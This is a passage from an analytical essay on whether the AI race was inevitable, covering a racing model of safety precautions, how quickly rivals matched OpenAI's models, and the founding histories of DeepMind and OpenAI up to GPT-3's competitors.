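More teams make a disaster more likely in every row. So does more information, though with five teams, knowing everyone's capability rather than only their own makes almost no difference. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When all capabilities are public and e is 1, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

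Extra teams can reduce the danger, however, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from about 2 percent with two teams to about 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Making every team's capability public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own, if enmity is low and skill matters little.

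The model supports the structural explanation because its teams cut corners even though they all want to avoid a disaster. But it doesn't represent time, so it can't show how much a decision affects the pace of AI. It also takes the number of teams and their enmity as given, and a decision that changes either of these changes the danger. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them, which would be pointless if nobody could alter the structure of the race.

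### How quickly rivals have caught up since GPT-3

AI companies have often matched each other's new models within months. The table measures each lag from OpenAI's first announcement to the other company's announcement.

| OpenAI's model | Rival model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL·E 2, which makes images from text (6 April 2022) | Google's Imagen (23 May 2022) | 1.5 months |
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | Google's Gemini Ultra (6 December 2023) | 9 months |
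| GPT-4 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (4 March 2024) | 12 months |
| GPT-4 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download (23 July 2024) | 16 months |
| o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering (12 September 2024) | Preview of DeepSeek's R1 (20 November 2024) | 2 months |
| o1-preview | Full release of DeepSeek's R1 (20 January 2025) | 4 months |

Whether Gemini Ultra matched GPT-4 is debatable. Google advertised a score of 90.0 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 86.4 percent for GPT-4, but it had used a more elaborate prompting method for Gemini. When Gemini was tested the same way as GPT-4, with five worked examples before each question, it scored 83.7 percent. Claude 3 Opus therefore has a better claim to be the first model to match GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so counting from then, Anthropic was about 19 months behind.

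Most of these examples would not count as multiple discovery. Potter excluded Thomas Hancock's method of vulcanising rubber because Hancock apparently started work on it only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Similarly, the companies that caught up with GPT-4 could use it and study its answers, and former OpenAI staff ran Anthropic. The lags show that rivals could follow a leader quickly, but not that they would have taken the same path without one.

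DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provides somewhat better evidence of independent work. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers, but it kept the details and the model's raw reasoning secret. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its own reasoning model on the day of R1's full release.

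By then both companies knew that long reasoning worked, so the coincidence doesn't prove that either would have succeeded at that time without o1. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. Still, DeepSeek is unlikely to have assembled its staff, chips and methods in the four months after o1-preview appeared. It must have had most of what it needed already, so a delay of several years without o1 seems improbable.

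Competitors took less time to match o1 than GPT-4, but two cases are too few to establish that labs were becoming easier to replace. The tasks also differed. To match GPT-4, a company had to train a very large model from scratch, whereas DeepSeek made R1 by further training a model it already had.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Some leaders of AI companies have argued that they should build AI because others will build it if they don't. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway," he continued, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December.

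Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor.

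The existence of a willing substitute can justify building AI only if the substitute would not take much longer and would not be more careful. Otherwise, staying out would buy time or make the world safer. The lags after GPT-4 and o1 give some support to the claim about speed, at least when the substitute is following a leader, but they provide no evidence about who would be more careful.

The argument can also hold for each company but not for all of them together. Suppose that only four companies can build a system, and each carries on because the other three would build it even if it stopped. Each is right about the others, but if all four stopped, nobody would build the system. Merton criticised a similar inference about science, that when several people make the same discovery, all but one of them are superfluous, as "logically air-tight and sociologically false". The additional researchers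 make it more likely that someone will succeed and that other scientists will notice the result.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts challenged the idea that nobody can hold back a valuable technology in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). Grace gives many examples of restraint:

- US regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.
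- Biologists in the 1970s paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while they worked out safety rules.
- Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic enhancement of people, even though they have not all agreed to abstain and some might gain an advantage from it.

These examples refute the claim that people always build a technology as soon as its benefits are large enough. They are weaker evidence about whether anyone could have stopped the AI race. The pause in DNA experiments lasted only a few years, and a large industry followed. Human cloning offers companies little to sell in the near future. The vaccine could have saved many lives, but the people who would have benefited were not rivals who could overtake the regulator by going ahead.

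In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, tries to specify when technology follows a predictable course. He proposes that economic and military competition can make it do so. If a technology makes its users richer or stronger, countries and companies that reject it tend to fall behind or adopt it later. This pressure is greatest where competition is intense, and its effects are easiest to see over long periods and across whole societies. Over a few years, or inside one organisation, people have much more freedom to choose.

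AI fits Dafoe's conditions for inevitability much better than human cloning does, because companies and governments compete directly over AI. But the same conditions support the claim that someone would have built powerful AI by the middle of the century more strongly than the claim that there would have been a chatbot race in 2023. Most disputes about particular decisions concern periods of a few years, where Dafoe's theory is weakest.

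Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that AI companies make their own choices look like facts of history. Barkett bases this on a close reading of two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman sums up the technical history in three words, "deep learning worked". For Barkett, the phrase leaves out the disputed research decisions, rival approaches and enormous investments that made it work. Altman also writes of a "path to the Intelligence Age", as if the destination existed whether or not anyone chose to go there. Neither essay mentions the possibility of a slower pace or of other institutions taking charge.

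Such language may help bring about the future it describes, because promises about a technology attract investors and skilled people. Barkett does not show that this happened, and acknowledges having no evidence about how readers reacted to the essays. Two essays are also a small sample. Even if Altman's phrase hides many choices, other people might have made similar ones. Barkett gives a good reason not to believe an outcome is inevitable just because people who profit from it say so, but doesn't show that the outcome could have been different.

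### Where the competitors came from

Critics of the structural explanation can also object that earlier decisions created the competition. If Fortune's account is right, the sale of DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI, which led to the founding of Anthropic. In that case, a small group of people who knew one another created much of the rivalry that, on the structural explanation, makes each of them replaceable.

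Early choices can also shape what later rivals compete over. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that Cold War spending entrenched chemical rockets by creating factories, infrastructure and expertise for them. Alternatives such as nuclear thermal engines, which were in theory better for some missions, stayed on the margins for decades. No nuclear thermal engine has flown, so that advantage remains unproven. But the example shows that two powerful rivals can compete hard for decades and still keep the approach they started with.

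A structuralist can reply that several large companies would have been competing in AI by the late 2010s even if Altman and Musk had never met. Google started its Brain research team in 2011, and Baidu and Facebook both opened AI laboratories in 2013, before OpenAI existed. These companies had money, data and computing power, and their commercial reasons to fear one another did not depend on Musk's opinion of Google.

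This is a good reply to the claim that there would have been no competition, but a weaker one to the claim that the competition would have been different. The existing laboratories did much of their work on problems such as recognising images and speech, and might have kept doing so for longer. There could also have been fewer competitors. In the racing model, when no team knows anyone's capability, having two teams instead of five reduces the chance of a disaster from 60 percent to zero.

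## Did the founding of DeepMind bring the pursuit of general AI forward?

In 2010 few scientists admitted to working on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shane Legg, whose doctoral thesis was called *Machine Super Intelligence*, was one of them. In 2009 he gave a talk predicting that AI would surpass humans by about 2030. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby says this talk led to the founding of DeepMind. Legg also warned that such AI could threaten humanity. When an audience member asked how to stop it, he giggled and repeated the question.

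Mallaby told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that Legg and Demis Hassabis met at a lecture on AI safety. Hassabis was a chess prodigy from a poor family in north London who turned down a seven-figure offer before he was 18, according to the publisher's description of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother.

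People who think the founding of DeepMind changed the course of AI may mean that it made AGI a respectable aim, that it drew talent and money into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or that it provoked others to found rivals. Each claim needs separate evidence, since different people could have had each of these effects if DeepMind had not existed.

### Who paid for DeepMind

Britain had few wealthy people who might invest in such a company, as Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026) notes. Hassabis came closest with David Gammon, a financier who thought that building AGI amounted to "finding God's algorithm". So Hassabis and Legg went to California for the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake humans. Legg introduced Hassabis there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, and Yudkowsky introduced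 them both to the investor Peter Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book Review*. Thiel had been an early funder of Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the New Statesman (2025) reports.

Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's house and talked about chess. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) describes the pitch, which was that the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths, and the best players understand how to use each.

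Thiel was interested but kept some distance, and in Mallaby's account the investment depended on a more enthusiastic colleague. Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, had championed the firm's investment in SpaceX and was looking for another Elon Musk. The other partners disliked the idea of investing in a London company. Thiel compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia, according to AI Book Review. Nosek promised to fly over for the board meetings, and Founders Fund bought half of DeepMind for $2 million.

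Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype and later a major donor to research on AI risk, invested in DeepMind through his fund. The fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company, although Tallinn is sometimes described as a founding investor.

As DeepMind needed larger sums, the partners at Founders Fund began to ask what it would sell. Hassabis thought anyone who asked this had not understood AGI. Nosek promised the firm would lead the third funding round, but at the last minute it invested without leading. By late 2012 Thiel considered DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post assessing Mallaby's biography.

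Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million. Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis concluded that Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company. Google could supply the compute that Hassabis wanted, and it agreed to leave DeepMind in London with some independence. Mallaby told Ferriss that Google then spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over ten years.

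The first investment looks much more contingent than the sale. In 2010 DeepMind depended on one enthusiast who had to win over sceptical colleagues. By 2014 it had at least three potential buyers, so the founders' choice probably affected who owned DeepMind more than whether it survived. DeepMind could perhaps have stayed independent. *Book review* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money without being sold, although with difficulty. But they did so after several years of impressive results in AI, which DeepMind could not show investors in 2013.

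### Would general AI have remained a fringe aim?

In *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of a book about Altman and Hassabis, Olson (2025) calls DeepMind the first company to try to build AI as intelligent as a person. Olson says that Hassabis risked ridicule from scientists by founding it, and credits him with the speed at which ChatGPT reached the public.

Without DeepMind, there would still have been a start-up pursuing AGI with some of the same funding. In 2010, the year DeepMind was founded, the neuroscientist Dileep George left Numenta, a company trying to reproduce the workings of the brain in software, to co-found Vicarious in California. Vicarious also aimed to build human-level AI, and Founders Fund backed both companies. But Vicarious never had much influence, so announcing the aim was evidently not enough to make it respectable. The company avoided the large neural networks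 that were about to succeed elsewhere, and a subsidiary of Google's parent company bought it in 2022.

Neural networks became respectable without much help from DeepMind. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against one another for a company with three employees, Geoffrey Hinton and the two students who had built AlexNet with him. Google won with a bid of $44 million. AlexNet's published results would explain such a price, and DeepMind had not yet published any that would. Thiel's complaint that AI had become too mainstream, which *Book review* finds bizarre for 2012, makes more sense given that auction.

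The buyers mostly had other aims, however. Google Brain, Facebook and Baidu wanted neural networks to recognise speech and images and to improve search and advertising. University groups studied learning in general, but a professor who promised human-level AI risked losing grants and colleagues' respect. Zuckerberg did not publicly commit his company to building general intelligence until January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. It is hard to name a large company that would have announced this aim before the late 2010s if DeepMind had never existed. Because of DeepMind, a well-funded laboratory probably began openly pursuing AGI several years earlier than one otherwise would have, though there is no independent case from which to measure the gap. OpenAI is not one, because its founders were reacting to DeepMind.

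It is less clear that anyone had to be aiming for AGI to invent the technology. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017 while looking for a better way to translate text, and they did not need to believe in AGI to do so. The belief matters more for what came next, when somebody had to decide to spend large sums on a system with no obvious product. Nosek's partners had objected to DeepMind on the same grounds.

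### What DeepMind did for reinforcement learning

Games suit reinforcement learning because the score provides the reward and a computer can play millions of rounds. Hassabis told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that games were "the perfect proving ground" for DeepMind's ideas. In December 2013 DeepMind presented a program that had learned to play several Atari video games from the images on the screen, and in March 2016 its AlphaGo program won at Go.

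Universities had developed most of the underlying ideas. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, finished a thesis on reinforcement learning and Go at the University of Alberta in 2009, before DeepMind existed. Alberta was the leading centre for reinforcement learning, but it lacked Google's computing power.

Go also provides a rare example of rivals who made progress before they knew that DeepMind had succeeded. In December 2014, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh published a neural network that predicted expert players' moves, and a group that included Silver published a similar one the same month. In November 2015, Facebook described its own Go program, Darkforest, which combined such a network with a search through possible moves, as AlphaGo did. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, but DeepMind did not reveal this until January 2016. Darkforest had reached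 only the level of a strong amateur and drew on the 2014 papers, so Facebook was behind DeepMind and not fully independent of it. But Facebook's very small team had come that far without knowing that AlphaGo worked, so it seems unlikely that programs would have taken more than a few extra years to beat the best human players without DeepMind.

DeepMind had a larger effect on what other researchers chose to study. OpenAI spent much of its first few years on reinforcement learning. It released a set of standard games and tasks for training AI programs and built a team of AI players for the video game Dota 2. Without DeepMind, fewer people would probably have worked on such problems, and there would probably have been less money for them.

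Whether this brought general AI closer depends on the period. In the late 2010s it may have delayed it, because the people and chips devoted to games were not available for language models. According to *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated the value of scaling in about 2019 and fell behind for a while. Effron, in *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*, instead attributes its later misses to Hassabis spreading DeepMind's effort across every promising approach, so that it did not concentrate enough on any one to produce ChatGPT or the programming tool Claude Code.

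But developers later used reinforcement learning to train language models too. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a program on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, and OpenAI used this method to make ChatGPT helpful. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 relied on reinforcement learning even more. So although language models might have been larger in 2019 without DeepMind, reasoning models might have been weaker in 2025.

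### Did DeepMind create its own rivals?

Hassabis hoped there would be no race. He imagined the best researchers working together in one place, as physicists did in the Manhattan Project, and believed a single laboratory could take responsibility for making AGI safe. In 2015 DeepMind held a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX and invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. Both heard DeepMind's plans and supported OpenAI when it launched that December. Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him, according to the passages that *Book review* quotes from Mallaby.

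This is largely Hassabis's side of the story, since Mallaby interviewed him for more than 30 hours. Musk had other grievances, including the failure of his bid for DeepMind and a late-night argument in which Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Fear of Google was a further motive. But the accounts agree that OpenAI's founders were reacting mainly to DeepMind. Mallaby told Mounk that Musk and Altman's early discussions were about being safer than DeepMind, "like a competitive safety thing".

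Without DeepMind, Musk might still have paid for a laboratory to compete with Google. Google would still have had its Brain team and Hinton, and Musk would still have had a reason to worry in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he recommended in 2014. But no part of Google would have been openly trying to build AGI. DeepMind may also have contributed to Musk's alarm, which Mallaby dates to 2012, when Musk first met Hassabis. A rival founded later, for other reasons, might have built products or paid for safety research without trying to reach AGI first.

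People who had worked at DeepMind also founded rival companies. Suleyman co-founded the chatbot company Inflection in 2022, and Arthur Mensch left DeepMind to co-found the French company Mistral in 2023. Silver left to start Ineffable Intelligence, a laboratory in London, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026). These people would have been capable researchers and managers anywhere, so DeepMind contributed by bringing them together and giving them experience of running large AI projects.

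Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. *Book review* questions this because much of the evidence in his biography suggests that Musk and Altman started a race for reasons unrelated to China. China is the usual explanation for why nobody could have stopped. Both views could be right if some race was likely by the 2020s, but not one between companies founded to make AGI safe.

### Did the people who warned about AI start the race?

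On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman has also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for this, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile.

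Altman's charge is a serious one for Yudkowsky, who thinks that AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. But Altman was not neutral. Yudkowsky had publicly criticised him two months earlier, and the head of an AI company benefits from sharing responsibility for the AI race with its best-known critic.

Yudkowsky did make the introduction to Thiel, but almost anyone at the conference could have done so, since Legg already knew people there and Thiel was a patron of the organisation that ran it. The conference and the community around it would have been much harder to replace. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had spent years persuading a small number of rich and talented people that AGI was possible and would matter more than anything else, and some of those people concluded that they should build it. DT Next adds that young admirers of Yudkowsky's writing took jobs at OpenAI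 and Google, and that employees of top AI companies still say his Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career.

Altman's claim about OpenAI is harder to check, since it concerns what influenced his own decision. He is in a good position to know, but he had also read Bostrom, and Musk had separate reasons for wanting a rival to DeepMind. Even if Yudkowsky's ideas were necessary for OpenAI, that would not make him the person who did most to accelerate AGI. The same reasoning would credit everyone whose work OpenAI needed, including the inventors of the transformer and the engineers who designed the chips it used.

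"I consider myself to have failed," Yudkowsky said in the talk reproduced in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He explained that he had tried to start the field of AI alignment early so that people would be in less of a rush later. He admits that the plan did not work, but this does not mean he accepts Altman's account of why. He puts much of the blame on OpenAI. According to Big Think, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that he realised on the day OpenAI launched that humanity probably would not survive.

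Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears judge the outcome less harshly. They argue that AGI would otherwise have come from companies such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook, whose leaders had no particular interest in the danger. They count it as an achievement that the heads of several leading laboratories say publicly that AI could kill everyone, because they think governments are more likely to act on a warning from the people building the technology.

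### A world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, wrote a short alternative history to support this more favourable view. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, prominent scientists such as Hinton never become worried, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

AlexNet still appears, but companies take years longer to start buying chips on a large scale. Reinforcement learning remains a tool for directing traffic and auctioning advertisements. The transformer emerges from work on translation, and cloud companies sell crude language models to businesses as one more service. The public learns about these models only in 2025, when they begin to take over office work. Hobbyists then discover that much larger models work much better, and big companies quietly copy their approach.

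By then chips are plentiful, so progress speeds up. At the start of 2027, companies spend billions of dollars on models that they use internally. There have been accidents, but managers responded to each with a new dashboard or a software patch, because nobody had given them a reason to expect anything worse. Progress started more slowly than *AI 2027* described but ends much faster, so dangerous AI arrives at about the same time, and people begin to take safety seriously when it may be too late.

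Manheim says that none of this is evidence, but the early steps are well grounded. Hinton's group built AlexNet without DeepMind, and the transformer came from research on translation. Large companies would also plausibly have scaled up language models more slowly without a laboratory committed to AGI.

The fast finish is much less well supported. In Manheim's story, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic, which greatly increases the world's supply of chips. Nothing in the story's starting point explains why this would happen. Without the licensing, slower investment in AI would probably have meant fewer AI chips, which would have limited the overhang. Manheim also invents the role of hobbyists, the secrecy of the companies' spending and the date of 2027. If scaling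 had started a few years late and then continued at an ordinary speed, dangerous AI would have arrived later.

Manheim's story also removes both the laboratories and the worry about AI. The worry had other sources. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines, and wondered whether people could keep them under control. A world with Bostrom's book but without DeepMind requires fewer changes to history than Manheim's, and slower progress there need not mean less attention to safety.

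People who think a later start would have been safer assume something close to that baseline. Researchers would have had more years to work on alignment before companies had a strong commercial reason to hurry, and governments would have had more time to prepare. Critics of the laboratories add that scientists take the danger seriously when they see what AI can do, whoever builds it. Hinton, for example, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, saying that recent language models had changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass people. If the same models had appeared in 2028, he or someone of similar standing might have given the same warning then.

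Manheim would answer that extra years help only if somebody uses them. Much of today's alignment research consists of experiments on large language models, which researchers could not have done before such models existed. A delay before 2020 would have given them more time for theory, while a delay now would let them study systems that resemble the ones they worry about. Hinton's example does not settle the matter either. By 2023 reporters had a name for the danger he described and specialists to consult, partly because Yudkowsky and others had started early.

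## Would language models have been scaled up when they were without OpenAI?

OpenAI's founders started from a counterfactual of their own. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from building AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. He was conceding that a new laboratory would not determine whether general AI arrived, but he hoped to change who led and what direction AI took. In June, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that safety be "a first-class requirement".

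In the emails from that year that have become public, neither man considered whether a new rival to Google would make AI arrive sooner. The main complaint against OpenAI later became that it had sped up AI development. In May 2020 it announced GPT-3, which was about ten times as large as any comparable language model, and within two years at least half a dozen other organisations had trained models of similar size. Critics say OpenAI prompted them to do so. Its defenders answer that chips were getting cheaper and models were growing anyway.

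### Who made OpenAI possible?

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. The trial in Oakland in April and May 2026 produced a lot of testimony about the founding, nearly all of it from people with money or reputation at stake.

"Without Elon Musk there would be no OpenAI, pure and simple," Musk's lawyer told the jury, according to Michigan Public (2026), which also reported that Musk had given about $38 million over roughly five years. Musk testified that he had come up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He also testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

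In a pretrial court filing, OpenAI (2025) gives a different account. Altman had discussed the idea with Brockman and then proposed it to Musk. In July 2015 they had dinner with Sutskever and others and discussed whether a new project could compete with DeepMind. Altman and Brockman began recruiting immediately afterwards, and by November they and Sutskever had made offers to the founding team. Musk asked for a larger role only after meeting the recruits.

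The emails support OpenAI's account of who had the idea. Altman proposed a laboratory, and Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation", although the two may have discussed it earlier. The emails support Musk more on funding. Brockman's draft announcement gave a figure of $100 million, but Musk told the others to announce $1 billion because anything much smaller would sound hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

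Musk never came close to giving that amount. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that when OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on this, he answered that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas. OpenAI (2024) said in March of that year that, as a non-profit, it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. By that count he supplied at most a third of the donations, though probably a larger share at the beginning.

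Recruiting was the contribution of Musk's that would have been hardest to replace. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and he wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk agreed to phone anyone who was wavering, but first asked whether Sutskever had firmly accepted. A promise of $1 billion was useful that day, even though Musk never kept it. Without Musk, Altman would probably still have started a smaller laboratory attached to Y Combinator, the start-up fund he ran, but Sutskever might have stayed at Google, which would have hurt OpenAI more than losing Musk's $38 million.

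The court did not settle any of this, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and the judge adopted that finding, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk's departure from OpenAI may have mattered as much to language models as his arrival. In January 2018 he told his co-founders that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. OpenAI's researchers would help build self-driving cars, and profits from the cars would eventually pay for AI research. Karpathy saw no other way to match Google's funding within a decade.

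The other founders refused the Tesla plan, and Musk left the board in February 2018, four months before OpenAI published its first GPT model. Altman testified that people then wondered where the money would come from, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company that could take investment and pay investors limited profits, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. If the founders had accepted Musk's plan, many of their researchers would have spent the next few years on self-driving cars, and it is hard to imagine Tesla paying for GPT-3 in 2020. The timing of GPT-3 therefore probably depended on the refusal in 2018 as well as the founding in 2015.

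### How OpenAI came to bet on scale

OpenAI did not start out believing in scaling. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that AI lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that large computer clusters, though worth having, "play a less important role". He added that the field was doing badly with language.

By July 2017 he thought that hardware limited what researchers could discover. He wanted to increase OpenAI's 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. OpenAI (2024) later attributed the change to its work on the video game Dota 2, which needed far more compute than the team had imagined.

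Even then, OpenAI was not planning to focus on language. Sutskever expected general AI to emerge from programs that competed with one another in simulated worlds, and Brockman still described this as the credible path in January 2018. The GPT models grew out of work by a few researchers, chiefly Alec Radford. In 2017, Radford and two colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one part of it had learned to track whether a review was favourable, without being trained to do so.

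Radford and others then switched to the transformer, which Google had just published, and trained it to predict the next word in thousands of books. The result, GPT-1, came out in June 2018 with 117 million parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. According to OpenAI, training GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much compute as training GPT-1.

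Such an increase would have been reckless without some reason to expect a return. In January 2020 a group at OpenAI published formulas, now known as scaling laws, that related a model's size, data and compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In the version that the GPT-3 paper used, the loss is 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 10 percent. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73.

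OpenAI could use the formula to estimate roughly how well a bigger model would predict text, but not what the model would be able to do. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, which GPT-2 could barely do, and no formula had predicted the size at which this would happen. OpenAI still had to believe that better prediction would lead to useful abilities.

### Did Google lack only the conviction?

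The best-known argument that the timing depended on OpenAI comes from *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay first published in 2020 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 needed no new invention. Its design dated from early 2018, its training text would have fitted on a laptop, and the training run cost about $5 million. By OpenAI's estimates, it took only about twice as much compute as DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs, excluding compute, at about $250 million, so GPT-3 would have cost about 2 percent of that.

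On Gwern's account, Google's laboratories had the people, the chips and the money but did not believe that a simple network would become generally intelligent if made large enough. Google Brain was too interested in products to fund such speculative work. DeepMind thought it had to work out the components of intelligence one at a time, using the brain as a guide, and saw no need to gamble because Google would keep funding it. OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at that approach, so it had little to lose by trying another.

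Baidu's record supports this, because the company had evidence that scaling worked and did not act on it. In December 2017 researchers at its Silicon Valley laboratory published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which reported that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition all fell along smooth curves as training data grew. The paper was public two years before OpenAI's scaling laws, but it did not lead Baidu to build a giant language model. Dario Amodei, who had noticed while working on speech recognition at Baidu that larger models kept improving, later led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI.

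Google's record fits the argument less well. In January 2017 Google researchers described a language model with up to 137 billion parameters, and in June 2020, a month after GPT-3, they published a translation model with 600 billion, which they must have started before they saw GPT-3. These models were sparse, meaning each word passed through only a small fraction of the parameters, so their sizes are not comparable with GPT-3's. But Google would not have built them if it disdained scale. It had also built T5, a conventional language model with 11 billion parameters, in October 2019. Google seems to have lacked the more specific belief that one very large text predictor could replace many specialised systems.

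DeepMind also changed course earlier than outsiders could tell from its publications. On 26 October 2020, Gwern noted that nobody else had yet trained a conventional model even as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and was older than GPT-3. The next month DeepMind began to train Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Outsiders learned about it only in December 2021.

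However, Gopher is weak evidence that DeepMind would have scaled up on its own, because the scaling effort that Geoffrey Irving described to Cottier began several months after GPT-2, and Irving had just come from OpenAI.

Gwern's essay was more accurate about the years before GPT-3 than about the years after it. Gwern thought few organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, let alone begin an arms race. On whether such a race would follow, the answer in an editorial note from October 2025 was "Roughly, yes". If results could convince Google's managers so quickly, their earlier lack of conviction was a less durable obstacle than a shortage of money or chips would have been.

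Even without OpenAI's example, people would have needed less conviction to scale up language models as prices fell. Companies and governments could have afforded a network the size of AlexNet years before 2012, but nobody built one until a graduate student could train it on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell by two-thirds a year, it would have dropped from $5 million in 2020 to about $560,000 in 2022 and $190,000 in 2023. Many managers would approve $190,000 without needing a theory of intelligence to justify it. Nvidia and Microsoft had already trained models with 8.3 and 17 billion parameters, respectively, partly to show off their chips and software.

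Critics of Gwern's argument concluded in 2020 that OpenAI was at most a few years ahead. They may well be right, but a few years could easily decide which company leads.

### Which of GPT-3's rivals were copying it?

The table lists some of the models that matched or exceeded GPT-3 in size. OpenAI published its paper on 28 May 2020.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced | Months after GPT-3 |
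| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners (China) | 200 billion | April 2021 | 11 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 204 billion | May 2021 | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 billion | August 2021 | 14 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia (US) | 530 billion | October 2021 | 16 |
| Gopher | DeepMind (UK) | 280 billion | December 2021 | 18 |
| PaLM | Google (US) | 540 billion | April 2022 | 22 |

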